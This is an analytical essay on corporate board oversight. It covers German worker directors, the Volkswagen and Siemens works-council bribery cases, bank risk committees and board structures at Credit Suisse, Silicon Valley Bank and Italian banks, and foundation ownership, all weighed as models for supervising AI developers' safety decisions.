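Among the companies that avoided tax most aggressively, those with worker directors paid about 7 percentage points more of their profit in tax, while among the most cautious companies they paid about 8 points less. Gleason and colleagues expected worker directors not to encourage tax saving in companies with large foreign sales, where it might involve moving jobs abroad. Among the most cautious companies, worker directors were associated with a tax rate about 10 points lower where foreign sales were small and about 5 points lower where they were large. Only the 10-point difference was statistically significant, and only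 weakly. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ.

Worker directors also behaved differently in financially weak companies, where they tolerated aggressive tax planning and no longer pushed up production or resisted office cuts. They seem to have put the company's survival ahead of saving every job.

These are comparisons between different companies, since only two in the accounting sample gained worker directors during the study. Gleason and colleagues repeated their tests at a false threshold of 1,000 employees and did not find the same patterns, which makes company size a less likely explanation. But even the favorable results are about money, and smaller abnormal accruals are not evidence that a board would hear about a failed safety test.

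### Promises to society

*Board-level codetermination* (Scholz and Vitols, 2019) is more relevant to the question of a public mission. It scored the strength of worker representation on the supervisory boards of 96 German companies from 0 to 100 and compared the scores with the companies' social policies from 2006 to 2014. According to Böckler Impuls' *Mitbestimmung fördert CSR* (2019), companies with higher scores were more likely to have substantive policies, such as job guarantees, separate sustainability reports and specific targets for cutting emissions. The score had no significant link with symbolic gestures, such as speeches about responsibility or membership of the UN Global Compact, which has few requirements for its members.

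In a later study of listed companies, *Unternehmensmitbestimmung und die sozialökologische Transformation*, Scholz (2023) found that a company scoring 100 for worker representation would have a sustainability rating 18.9 points higher than an otherwise average company scoring 0. The rating was more strongly linked to company size than to worker representation.

The union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung funded the first study and published the second. More importantly, both measured policies and ratings more than conduct. Job guarantees, one of the substantive policies, benefit the workers themselves. Scholz acknowledges that rating agencies often disagree about the same company and rely heavily on yes-or-no questions. In September 2015, the Dow Jones Sustainability Index named Volkswagen the leader of its industry about a week before US regulators accused the company of cheating on emissions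 tests.

### How managers win worker directors over

German works council members get no extra pay for the role. Full-time members keep the pay they would have earned in their old job, including normal raises. A welder who chairs a works council might therefore earn a welder's wage while negotiating with executives who earn forty times as much. The company estimates what the member's normal career would have paid, so managers can favor a council member they negotiate with by making a generous estimate.

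Managers who favor works council members may also be favoring their own overseers. *Board-Level Codetermination in Germany* (Sadowski, 2021) cites a survey in which 97% of employee representatives on supervisory boards were also works council members. German law makes it a crime to favor works council members because of their office, but prosecutors can pursue the offence only if the company, the works council or a union asks them to, so an arrangement that suits all of them goes unprosecuted.

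Managers can also offer jobs instead of money. Suppose the bed maker's chief executive wants to buy a rival and fears that two shareholder representatives will vote no. The worker directors agree to vote yes if the company promises to keep an old plant open for five years. This may be a good bargain. Sadowski argues that members of a German board are supposed to find the company's interest by negotiating with each other, and that they must all put that interest first. The bargain becomes capture if the worker directors also agree, perhaps tacitly, to stop asking about the rival's accounts. Gleason and colleagues cite Lin and others (2019), who found higher executive pay at companies with worker directors, and read this as a sign of an alliance between managers and worker directors.

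A large shareholder can make the same kind of bargain. On a board of 20, an owner who controls only one of the ten shareholder seats can win a vote 11 to 9 with the support of all ten worker directors. The owner can easily offer them growth, because it brings jobs and the owner may want it anyway. Employees can even dominate the owners' side themselves, as they did at Banca Popolare di Milano, an Italian cooperative bank.

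According to *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, a review from the American think tank EPI, worker directors often defer to shareholder representatives even without a bargain, because they know that workers do well when the company does.

### Siemens pays for a friendlier opponent

Siemens secretly funded an employee association that suited it, the AUB. The AUB presented itself as an independent alternative to IG Metall, the powerful metalworkers' union, and ran candidates for works councils. Between 2001 and 2006, Siemens gave the AUB's leader, Wilhelm Schelsky, about €30 million, disguised as payment for consulting and training. Employees who voted for the AUB because they disliked the union did not know that their employer was funding it.

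A Nuremberg court convicted Schelsky and a former Siemens executive in 2008. On appeal, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2010) held that breaking the law on works council elections is not automatically criminal breach of trust. The broken rule must also protect the company's money, and the election rule doesn't meet that test because it exists to protect the election. A company that spends money to rig its staff's representation may therefore face a lighter charge than one that wastes the same amount on something else.

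Siemens influenced who stood for election, which is different from doing favors for representatives once they are elected. Rules on worker directors' pay or conduct would not have caught this. An AI company that gave its staff board seats would need to make candidates and staff groups disclose who funds them.

### Volkswagen's works council leader

In June 2005 news broke that Volkswagen had been giving bonuses and paid trips to works council leaders. The personnel director, Peter Hartz, had approved almost €2 million in special bonuses for the council's chair, Klaus Volkert, according to The Local's *Former VW execs charged in corruption case* (2008). The payments ran for ten years and were meant to smooth relations with the workforce, according to IndustryWeek's *Former VW Union Boss Jailed for Corruption*, which also mentions exotic travel and prostitutes. Volkert sat on the supervisory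 board, so he helped decide whether Hartz kept his job while secretly receiving bonuses that Hartz had approved.

Hartz received a suspended two-year sentence and a fine in 2007. The next year a court in Braunschweig sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison. According to Just Auto's *Germany*, the judge said Volkert knew he got the money only because of his works council post, and that it reached him outside the usual channels. The BGH (2009) rejected his appeal.

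The prosecutors did not need to prove that Volkert had changed any vote. Someone who receives €200,000 a year from management may become more sympathetic to its position, and board minutes would not show it.

The sociologist Dombois, in *Die VW-Affäre* (2009), attributes the affair partly to the people involved and to Volkswagen's unusually close relations between management and labor. But he also sees a general risk. A works council leader who also has influence on the supervisory board, in the union and in politics can negotiate good compromises, but power is then concentrated in a few people who can be bought together and whose dealings ordinary employees can hardly follow.

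### The emissions fraud

From 2007 to 2015, Volkswagen fitted at least 11 million vehicles with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2016), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post in which Charles Elson, Craig Ferrere and Nicholas Goossen summarise their 2015 paper.

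As at Wirecard, outsiders uncovered the deception, not the supervisory board. Researchers at West Virginia University tested cars on the road, and American regulators demanded explanations for more than a year before Volkswagen admitted it in September 2015. A Braunschweig court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud in 2025. No court has found that a worker director knew about the software.

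But the worker directors helped keep the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in office. In April 2015 the board's chair, Ferdinand Piëch, tried to remove Winterkorn because his performance had disappointed him. The works council leader backed Winterkorn, as did the premier of Lower Saxony, the state where Volkswagen has its headquarters. Piëch's cousin Wolfgang Porsche didn't support the removal either, and Piëch had to resign. The dispute wasn't about emissions, so a different result would probably not have exposed the fraud, but it showed future chief executives that they needed the support of the works council and the state government.

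### The 2023 ruling and the law that followed

Volkswagen continued to pay works council members generously after Volkert's conviction. Between 2011 and 2016, a period that overlapped with the emissions fraud, the company put several of them in pay grades reserved for managers and gave them bonuses of €80,000 to €560,000 a year. Prosecutors charged two former personnel directors and two former personnel managers, and put the damage to the company at more than €4.5 million, according to Global Workplace Insider's *Remuneration of works councils liability trap for HR managers* (2023).

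A lower court acquitted all four because it thought they had not knowingly broken the law. The BGH (2023) overturned the acquittals on January 10, 2023, and ordered a new trial. It confirmed that managers who overpay works council members can be guilty of criminal breach of trust. According to the law firm Freshfields (2023), the judges thought intent was especially likely for bonuses. Prosecutors can pursue breach of trust without a complaint from the people who made the arrangement, which they cannot do for the offense of favoring works council members.

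Volkswagen said the ruling could have far-reaching effects on codetermination and even on Germany's competitiveness, according to a question in Lower Saxony's parliament. Companies across the country worried that managers could go to prison for honest mistakes, and some cut works council members' pay.

Since Parliament changed the law in July 2024, a works council member's pay must normally follow that of colleagues who had comparable jobs when the member took office. The company and works council can agree on how to choose those colleagues, and courts can overturn the result only if it is grossly wrong. Members can also receive the pay of a better job if they meet the company's requirements for it.

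This gives honest companies more certainty and protects members from managers who would punish them by holding down their pay. But it also lets the two sides write the pay rules together, even though both benefit from a cosy relationship. A company that wanted staff to oversee it could instead have an independent party set members' pay, or publish a fixed amount before anyone stands for election.

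### Did codetermination cause the fraud?

Elson and colleagues argue that codetermination weakened oversight at Volkswagen. One of their arguments starts from the usual arrangement, in which managers supervise workers and the board supervises managers. If workers sit on the board, they help supervise the managers who are meant to catch them slacking, and a company that stops looking for slackers may also miss lawbreakers. But the engineers who wrote software to fool a laboratory test were working hard at something managers wanted.

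Elson and colleagues' argument about information is more convincing. Shareholder representatives who do not want workers involved in a decision may settle it informally with managers, hold fewer meetings and hand out papers late, so the board learns less. Worker seats then do harm even if the worker directors behave perfectly. Elson and colleagues describe this as common in codetermined companies, but they do not show that it kept the emissions problem from Volkswagen's board.

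The main argument is that everyone with power at Volkswagen wanted the company to grow. Piëch wanted to build the world's biggest carmaker, while the worker directors and Lower Saxony's politicians wanted more jobs. Good compliance depends on people who distrust each other a little, and their shared goal gave them little reason to.

Family control could explain much of this even without worker directors. The Porsche and Piëch families owned 31.5% of the company's equity but controlled 50.7% of the votes and five board seats, and could choose the chair. Nobody could take over the company without their consent. Elson and colleagues themselves suggest that Piëch cared more about power than money, and an owner with those priorities would not need workers' encouragement to make the company bigger.

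Lower Saxony's role is harder to separate from the workers'. The state owned 12.4% of the equity but held 20% of the votes, enough to veto major shareholder decisions under a special Volkswagen law, and it appointed two board members. Those two and the ten worker directors made up 12 of the 20 members. The same law requires a two-thirds board vote to build or move a plant, so the worker directors can block either on their own. Workers at Volkswagen therefore had much more power than the ordinary German rules provide. Hundreds of other companies split board seats equally between workers and shareholders, and most have never done anything comparable.

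Companies without any worker directors have also cheated on diesel emissions. In 1998 seven truck engine makers, including Caterpillar and Cummins, agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion over US charges that their engines switched off pollution controls on the highway. In December 2023 Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion over similar claims about pickup trucks. Neither Caterpillar nor Cummins had worker directors, a controlling family or a state shareholder.

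Keeping workers off the board does not ensure that it pays attention to safety either. Boeing had no worker directors when two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a shareholder lawsuit against Boeing's directors to proceed because the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no proper system for monitoring safety.

These cases show that companies can commit this kind of fraud without worker directors. They do not show whether worker directors make it more or less likely, because nobody has counted the frauds that did not happen. *Employee Participation in Corporate Governance and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Gelter 2016) offers a simpler explanation for Volkswagen. Workers and shareholders both gained while the cheating helped to sell cars, so which of them elected the board mattered little compared with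 whether the company had an effective system for catching lawbreaking. This explanation fits the evidence better than blaming codetermination, but it also means that Volkswagen's worker directors gave the public no added protection.

### What workers have reason to police

Workers have good reasons to police managers who hide profits before wage talks, neglect dangerous machines or move jobs abroad. They also have more reason than most investors to fear a reckless gamble, because a welder whose employer collapses loses a whole income, while an investor with shares in 200 companies hardly notices. Overland and Samani give this greater exposure as one reason worker directors might want honest accounts.

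Gelter distinguishes a company's responsibility to the people it has long-term contracts with, such as its employees, from its responsibility to everyone else. The two can conflict. Suppose the bed maker's engineers discover that the side rail can trap a patient's arm. The company would certainly lose 300 jobs if it recalled the bed. It would lose 1,000 if it kept quiet and the public found out, but the worker directors think there is only a 10% chance of discovery. If they count only jobs, they will prefer silence, which has an expected loss of 100 jobs. If the chance of discovery were 50%, the expected loss would be 500 jobs and they would support the recall. The number of injured patients affects this calculation only by making discovery more likely.

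Shareholders who care only about money would reason the same way. Real worker directors need not be so selfish, and some would insist on a recall because they could not live with the injuries. But a company cannot count on such people being elected. Tough outside testing and heavy penalties would more often make the decent choice the self-interested one too, for worker directors as well as for managers.

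Some of the worst harms involving AI models could be hard to trace to a particular developer. If criminals use several models to plan an attack, investigators may never learn which one gave them the crucial help. Staff would then have little reason to fear losing their jobs over an unsafe release, and those who held shares might lose a lot of money if the release were delayed.

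## What do banks with separate boards show?

A separate supervising board has not been enough to keep banks safe. Swiss law kept Credit Suisse's executives off its board of directors, yet the bank went through years of scandals and needed a rescue in March 2023. Bank boards have some protections that other companies' boards lack, but most come from regulators and would also work with a single board.

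### Why banks are a close comparison

When a bank fails, much of the damage falls on people who had no say in how it was run. Suppose a bank has €100 million in assets, funded by €95 million from depositors and €5 million from shareholders. Its managers find a bet that is equally likely to gain €10 million or lose €12 million, so it loses €1 million on average. The shareholders keep the €10 million if the bet succeeds but lose only their €5 million if it fails, because the depositors, or whoever insures them, lose the other €7 million. The shareholders therefore gain €2.5 million on average, and a board acting in their interest would approve the bet.

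An AI developer's shareholders are in a similar position to a bank's if a model could do more damage than the company is worth. Directors of both banks and AI developers also have to judge technical risks that specialists below them understand better.

Two differences limit the comparison with frontier AI companies. Banks measure most of their risks in money and have records of many past failures to learn from. They also have a regulator that can inspect them, reject their directors and close them down.

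### Two jobs, on one board or two

EU banking law distinguishes between managing a bank and supervising its managers, but lets each country decide whether one board or two should do these jobs. The EU's guidelines on who is fit to serve apply to both structures without favouring either, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA and ESMA consult on the revised suitability assessment framework* (2026). The law forbids a chief executive from chairing the supervising directors. The EBF, the European banks' lobby group, reads this ban as unconditional, but says the chair may still do other executive work.

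The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes detailed guidelines under this law. It published its final report on new internal governance guidelines on November 5, 2026, according to RegAlert's *Governance regulation in European Union*. The August 2025 draft treated the management and supervisory functions separately. It also required a written statement of duties for every board member, senior manager and "key function holder", according to A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on revised guidelines on internal governance under CRD VI* (2025). Key function holders, such as the head of risk, have great influence on a bank but sit on neither board. Written duties make it harder for any of these people to blame someone else after a failure.

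Switzerland requires banks to have separate bodies for supervision and management, and members of the supervising body, the board of directors, normally may not work in management. But a Swiss board of directors also sets the company's overall direction and can give executives instructions, which a German supervisory board can't do. Credit Suisse's board therefore had more power than a German bank's supervisory board.

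### Who may join a bank's board

Section 25d of the German Banking Act requires members of a bank's supervisory board to be reliable, know enough to judge the bank's business and have enough time for the job. Claaßen's *25 d KWG Verwaltungs- oder Aufsichtsorgan* reproduces an older version of the section for bank auditors. A major bank's board members can normally hold four supervisory seats in total, or two if they also have an executive job, compared with the ordinary limit of ten.

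The rules became stricter on April 1, 2026, when a reform act known as BRUBEG took effect. BaFin, the German financial regulator, can now order a bank not to appoint someone who appears unfit or whose application lacks essential information. Banks with more than €30 billion in assets must report a new supervisory board chair at least 30 working days before the person starts, according to *Schlüsselfunktionsinhaber in Banken 2026* (Christoffer and Insam, 2026).

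In practice, a fitness test relies heavily on what candidates write about themselves. Christoffer and Insam describe a questionnaire in which candidates rate their own banking experience as extensive, solid or slight. The bank then checks the answers against documents such as a CV and a criminal record certificate. This should catch a candidate with no relevant experience, but it may miss one who has spent thirty years in banking and doesn't understand the bank's newest product.

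Worker directors have to meet the same standards, but the bank does not choose them. The EBA (2026) consulted until May 25 on draft fitness guidelines under which a bank would assess such members immediately after their appointment and give them up to 12 months to become suitable, for example through training. An AI developer could do the same, teaching its safety researchers to read accounts and its investors' representatives to read test results.

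### A direct line to the head of risk

Under § 25d, a large bank's supervisory board must have a risk committee, which advises the board on how much risk the bank should take and helps it check that senior staff keep to that limit. The committee also examines whether the bank's pay rewards people for ignoring risk, and it can hire outside experts. Most usefully, it decides what risk information managers must provide, in what format and how often, so they can't simply choose what to report.

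The committee's chair can also question the heads of risk control and internal audit directly. Bank boards held this right years before Germany gave a similar one to audit committees in 2021. The law used to require that managers be told of every such inquiry, but BRUBEG added the word *grundsätzlich*, which in German legal language usually means "as a rule". This suggests that the chair may keep an inquiry confidential in exceptional cases, although the Act does not specify which ones.

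BRUBEG also makes it easier for the heads of risk control, compliance and internal audit to warn the supervisory board about risky developments. They may report to it without going through the managers. The managers need the board's prior consent to remove them, although the chair can give provisional consent in an urgent case. The board's pay committee directly oversees their pay. A head of risk who warns the board about the chief executive therefore has some protection against losing the job or a bonus.

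The penalties are also much larger than the €5,000 fines in ordinary company law. According to Christoffer and Insam, BaFin can impose penalties of up to €50,000 a day on bank board members and other responsible people for continuing violations. But the new rules have been in force for only eight months, and no bank has yet gone through a crisis under them.

Some banks add their own rules. Deutsche Bank's *Terms of Reference for the Risk Committee of the Supervisory Board* (2025) requires most members of the committee to be independent and bars the chair of the supervisory board and former members of the management board from leading it.

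Austrian banks also need their supervisory board's express prior consent for every large exposure of at least €500,000, according to JUSLINE's *§ 28b BWG Besondere Pflichten der Organe bei Krediten*. EU law defines a large exposure as one worth at least a tenth of the bank's core capital. The board may not approve these exposures in advance as a batch, and it must receive a report on each at least once a year. As with the German consent list, a loan that managers make without permission is still valid. The Austrian rule is nevertheless a useful model for AI companies, because the law sets the threshold and managers cannot get blanket approval for a year's decisions.

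### Did more competent boards lose less money?

Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, used biographies to measure the finance and management experience of the 592 supervisory board members of Germany's 29 largest banks. They then compared this experience with each bank's losses in the financial crisis. Members at state-owned banks had much less of both kinds of experience than members at private banks, and banks whose boards had less financial competence tended to have larger losses.

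Some owners understood little about the banks they supervised. SachsenLB, which belonged mainly to the state of Saxony and local savings banks, nearly collapsed in August 2007 because a subsidiary in Dublin had invested heavily in securities linked to American mortgages. Saxony had to guarantee up to €2.75 billion of possible losses when it sold the bank.

But the study can't separate the effects of board competence and state ownership very well. State-owned regional banks borrowed large sums cheaply before they lost their government guarantees in 2005. They had to invest that money, and even an expert board might have struggled to find enough good investments. With only 29 banks in the study, it is hard to tell how much of the losses came from inexperienced boards and how much from the pressure to invest.

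American evidence suggests that financial expertise on a board can even make a bank's results worse. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. The experts may have understood the risks and accepted them because shareholders stood to gain. *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards also had worse returns during the crisis.

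These findings can be consistent with Hau and Thum's. Directors need to understand a product to tell that it is dangerous, and they also need a reason to stop it. If an AI developer filled its board with machine learning experts who held its shares, the directors would understand its products but might have less reason to stop a dangerous one.

### Does it matter who hears from the risk officer?

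Banks usually have a chief risk officer, who estimates how much the bank could lose and sets limits on what its traders and lenders may do. If this officer reports to the chief executive, the chief executive can ignore a warning or tone it down before the board sees it.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* that US banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Conventional measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had no clear link to performance or were associated with worse results.

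This is some of the most useful evidence for AI oversight, because a company can change who its risk officer reports to without changing its board's structure. The US banks all had one-tier boards. But they chose their own reporting lines, and a cautious bank may be more likely both to let its risk officer report to the board and to avoid bad mortgages. Shareholder returns are also an imperfect measure of safety, although in a crisis they do fall when a bank has taken too much risk.

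Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large US bank holding companies on a broader measure of the risk officer's standing, which included whether the officer was among the best-paid executives and how active the board's risk committee was. Companies with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses. The same caution applies, since a bank that takes less risk for other reasons may also pay its risk officer well.

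Both studies suggest that a second board would do little for safety if the person running the tests had no access to that board, or had so little standing that the company could ignore the results.

### Credit Suisse

In March 2021, Credit Suisse froze about $10 billion of investment funds that held debts arranged by Greensill Capital, a finance company that soon collapsed. Later that month, the bank lost about $5.5 billion because Archegos, an American investment firm, could not cover its losses on shares it had bought with the bank's help.

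The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, found serious failures of risk management in both cases. Archegos's positions with Credit Suisse had grown to $24 billion, more than half of the banking group's equity. In the Greensill case, the bank let the managers responsible for the business look into warnings about it, and those managers relied on Greensill's founder, Lex Greensill, for answers. The bank also gave FINMA partly false and overly positive information, so the regulator, like a supervisory board, could be misled by the company it was overseeing.

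Credit Suisse's board was willing to replace executives, and it changed the chief executive in 2015, 2020 and 2022. FINMA (2023), in *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis*, blames the crisis on the bank's failure to carry out its strategy consistently, and on repeated scandals and management mistakes that gradually destroyed confidence in the bank. Bonuses stayed high even in years when the bank lost money. A new chief executive could not quickly fix a pay system and culture that had lasted through earlier changes of chief executive.

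Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA's inspectors made 108 on-site visits to the bank, listed 382 problems for it to fix, and rated 113 of them as high or critical risks. But FINMA had no power to fine the bank. In its report, it asks for that power and for rules that make individual senior managers responsible for particular tasks.

Clients withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs from Credit Suisse in the last quarter of 2022. In March 2023, bank failures in the United States frightened investors, and the withdrawals sped up again. Over a weekend, the Swiss government arranged for the rival bank UBS to take over Credit Suisse, with public guarantees and emergency loans.

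In December 2024, a parliamentary commission of inquiry held the bank's directors and executives responsible for years of mismanagement. It also judged FINMA's supervision only partly effective, and particularly criticised the regulator for easing capital rules in 2017, which made the parent bank look stronger than it was.

Credit Suisse's board was legally separate from its executives, had power over strategy, and was backed by a regulator that had found hundreds of problems, but it did not correct them in time. The commission's report and FINMA's do not show that a single board would have done better, and the bank might have failed sooner with executives on its board. An AI developer's board might have far less time to correct problems. A bank can survive years of bad decisions as long as its clients stay, whereas a single release of a dangerous model could do irreversible harm.

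### Employees in control at Banca Popolare di Milano

At Banca Popolare di Milano, employees held power as owners, without any codetermination law. It was a cooperative bank in which each member had one vote, regardless of how many shares they owned. Suppose such a bank has 50,000 members, but only 3,000 come to the annual meeting and 2,000 of them work for the bank. The employees can then elect the board even if they own only 2% of the shares. In Milan, employees organised through an association, Amici della BPM ("Friends of BPM"), which had close links to the unions and for years largely decided who ran the bank.

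By 2011 the bank needed to raise €800 million in capital, and outside investors had little reason to provide it if employees would control how the bank used it. The Bank of Italy, the central bank and banking supervisor, objected to the association's influence on management, including on promotions, and pressed for change. In October 2011 the members adopted a two-tier structure. They would still elect the supervisory board, but a separate management board would run the bank. Andrea Bonomi, an investor who had bought a large stake, became chair of the management board.

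The idea was to keep employees at a distance from daily management without taking away their votes. It worked only for a while. Bonomi wanted to turn the bank into an ordinary company, or something close to it, but employees and unions strongly resisted. In December 2013 the members elected a new supervisory board with the support of employee and pensioner groups, and Bonomi left. Because the supervisory board appointed the managers, whoever controlled the members' meeting still controlled the bank indirectly.

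A 2015 law finally ended the employees' dominance by forcing large cooperative banks to become ordinary companies, in which votes depend on shares. The bank merged with Banco Popolare at the start of 2017, and the new group did not keep the two-tier structure.

This case is a warning for AI companies whose employees might hold many votes, as shareholders or as members of a controlling body. A second board can't protect a mission from the group that elects that board. The case does not show that employees elected to a minority of seats would behave the same way, since they would not control promotions or choose the chief executive.

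### Why Intesa Sanpaolo gave up its second board

Intesa Sanpaolo, one of Italy's largest banks, was created in 2007 by a merger between Banca Intesa in Milan and Sanpaolo IMI in Turin, and it had two boards from then until 2016. Each board had its own chair, so each side of the merger could fill one of the posts. Giovanni Bazoli of Intesa was the first chair of the supervisory board, and Enrico Salza of Sanpaolo was the first chair of the management board. The structure thus helped the two banks share power, regardless of its effect on oversight.

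Italian law lets a company give its supervisory board a say in strategy, and Intesa did so. Both boards therefore discussed the same plans, which slowed decisions and made it less clear who was responsible for them. In February 2016 shareholders voted to replace them with one board of up to 19 members. The bank said this structure would be simpler and more familiar to foreign investors. UBI Banca, another large Italian bank, made the same change in 2019.

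Intesa kept some separate supervision. Its new board had to include a management control committee, made up only of independent directors, which took over much of the checking. These directors also sat on the full board and took part in its decisions. An AI developer could do the same if it found that two full boards mostly repeated each other's discussions.

### One group of directors for a bank and its parent

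Most large American banks belong to a holding company, and both the bank and its parent have a board. This resembles a two-tier structure, but often the same people sit on both boards. They are then supposed to protect the bank's safety as directors of the bank and the shareholders' interests as directors of the parent.

These aims are usually compatible, but not when the parent wants the bank's money. By late 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had large losses on long-term bonds because interest rates had risen. In December it still paid a dividend of about $294 million to its parent, SVB Financial Group. It failed three months later, after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. In January 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, sued 17 former officers and directors, alleging that they mismanaged the bank's investments and let the dividend drain capital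 the bank needed. An independent bank board might have refused to pay the dividend, but directors who also served the parent had a reason to approve it.

The Federal Reserve's own review (2023) found that management had not given the board adequate information about the bank's risks and that the board had not held managers accountable. The bank also had no permanent chief risk officer for much of 2022. Supervisors had issued 31 safety warnings that were still unresolved when the bank failed, so again they had noticed many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them.

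American regulators had already seen the danger of shared boards. In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidelines calling for a large bank's board to include at least two members who were not executives of the bank or its parent. But these two could be outside directors of the parent, so the guidelines did not require anyone to serve the bank alone. They did not apply to Silicon Valley Bank, which had a state charter. The same concern arises at OpenAI, where the boards of the nonprofit and the company it controls overlap.

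### Which protections came from the second board?

If a German bank moved its supervisory board members onto a single board with its executives, it could keep fitness tests, limits on outside seats, a risk committee without executives, and a head of risk whom managers could not dismiss on their own. Banks with one-tier boards are expected to have similar protections under EU law. The bank would mainly lose the rule that no executive may vote on supervisory decisions, and the freedom to discuss executives in their absence at every meeting. A one-tier board can keep most of that freedom by holding some meetings without executives.

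A bank regulator has powers that a board can hardly give itself. BaFin can reject an unfit board member whom shareholders want, whereas a company's own nominating committee usually depends on the shareholders who elect the board. A regulator can also send in its own inspectors and require the bank to hold more capital. These powers mean that a bank's shareholders and executives cannot remove every overseer they dislike, but the regulator may still act too late, as happened at Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank.

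An AI company could adopt much of the banking model on its own, for example by giving its head of safety testing the same access to the board and protection from dismissal as a bank's head of risk. But banks must follow these rules by law, whereas an AI company's shareholders might be able to repeal rules it adopted voluntarily. Those rules would then be weakest when a release was most profitable.

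## Can a supervisory board guard a public mission?

A supervisory board can guard a public mission only if the company has one, set by its charter, its owner or the law. German law requires both boards to serve the company's interest, which lets them consider the public but rarely forces them to. In some European companies, a foundation holds the votes and can replace the board. In many English hospitals, a council of local people and staff chooses the outside directors. Both arrangements put a body with a public purpose above the board, but the hospital councils have had much less influence than their legal powers suggest.

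### What the company's interest covers

German board members are judged by whether they serve the company's interest, but *The interest of the company* points out that no statute defines it. The Stock Corporation Act of 1937 required managers to run a company for the good of the business, its workforce and the nation. Its 1965 successor omitted this requirement. The legal scholar Rühmkorf notes that the current Act barely specifies whose interests count. Lawyers long assumed that the company's interest included the interests of workers and other groups as well as shareholders, but some now dispute this.

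Suppose the hospital-bed maker could spend €2 million replacing the weak side rails on beds it has already sold, though no law requires it to. If the company's interest means long-term shareholder value, the board may spend the money if it expects the better reputation to be worth more than €2 million. If the company's interest also includes the interests of other groups, the board may also count the patients' safety for its own sake. Germany's corporate governance code, which isn't binding, falls somewhere between these positions. In the foreword, the Commission on the German Corporate Governance Code tells both boards to consider shareholders, the workforce and other groups connected with the company, but it states the aim as the company's survival and "sustainable value creation".

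The idea's history also limits its use here. According to *Shareholder-Stakeholder Debates*, German and French lawyers worked in countries where many companies had a dominant shareholder, and some of their theories seemed to defend the company against its own shareholders. Stopping an owner from stripping a bed maker's assets does not by itself protect patients from the bed maker.

German courts have mostly set outer limits on how boards may give away company money. In 2001 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a transport company's payments to a football club. It held that managers may support sport, science or social causes with company money, but that a gift can be a criminal breach of trust if, for example, it is out of proportion to the company's earnings, hidden from colleagues and made for personal reasons. In 2005 the court held that members of Mannesmann's supervisory board, who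 had approved bonuses after Vodafone took over the company, could not hand out money that the company did not owe and that would bring it no benefit. A board may therefore make some sacrifices for the public, but it can't run an ordinary company as a charity.

Within these limits, the business judgment rule leaves members a lot of freedom, as the Frankfurt School notes. If the bed maker's board informed itself properly, a court would probably accept its decision whether it replaced the side rails or not. An AI developer's supervisory board would be similarly free to delay or approve a risky model, unless a law settled the matter.

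A company can narrow this freedom by writing a purpose into its by-laws. When the small insurance company's manager began dealing in land, this was clearly outside its business under any theory of the company's interest. But shareholders can change a German company's stated business by a majority of three quarters of the capital represented at the vote. A mission in the by-laws therefore also needs an owner who wants to keep it, or a law that shareholders cannot change.

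### Foundations as owners

Some founders solve this problem by giving their shares to a foundation. Schroeder and Thomsen, in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, count a company as foundation-owned if a foundation holds at least 20% of the votes. The founder writes a charter that the foundation's board must follow, and a public authority supervises the foundation. The usual goals are charity, support for the founding family and the company's survival. They don't include making the company's own products safe, so a foundation may have a public mission that doesn't cover what the company sells.

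Votes and profits do not always go to the same place.

| Company | Who has the votes | Who has the claim on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch | A separate trust company, about 93%; mostly the Bosch family for the rest | A charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, about 94% |
| Carl Zeiss | The Carl Zeiss Foundation, all | The same foundation, which funds science |
| Novo Nordisk | The Novo Nordisk Foundation, more than 70% | The foundation, more than 25%; other shareholders, the rest |

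At Bosch, the people who vote through the trust company have almost no claim on the profits, which benefit a charity that has no vote. This removes one reason for the voters to put money first, but it doesn't make them independent of management, since former Bosch executives have led the trust company.

Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company, has two classes of shares, and the class held by its controlling foundation carries ten times as many votes per share as the other. If a foundation owned 25 of a company's 100 shares on these terms, it would have 250 votes and the other shareholders would have 75, giving the foundation 77% of the total. The company could raise three quarters of its share capital from other investors without the foundation losing control, which would matter to an AI developer that needs billions for computing power.

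Studies have mostly found that foundation-owned companies perform about as well as others, or slightly better, though there are good reasons to expect them to do badly. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) explains that their board members have less to gain from profit and so less reason to monitor managers, and that a company may grow slowly if it can't sell shares to the public.

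*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) uses Danish data to compare how companies with different owners behave. Foundations kept their stakes longer than other owners did. Their companies had less debt, scored higher on an index of long-term behavior and replaced managers less often. Low debt could help an AI developer that wants to delay a release, because lenders would have less influence over it. Managers' longer tenure is harder to interpret, since it could come from patience or weak oversight.

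Thomsen argues in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* that foundation ownership can help a company pursue social and environmental goals, but only with exceptional leadership and strong governance. Evidence about debt and management turnover doesn't show whether a foundation would stop a profitable product because it was dangerous.

### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced the board

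In August 2025 Novo Nordisk appointed a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, to revive sales of its weight-loss drug Wegovy. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation, began attending the company's board meetings as an observer, according to Fortune (2025). No executives sit on the board, so it resembles a German supervisory board, although it has more say over strategy.

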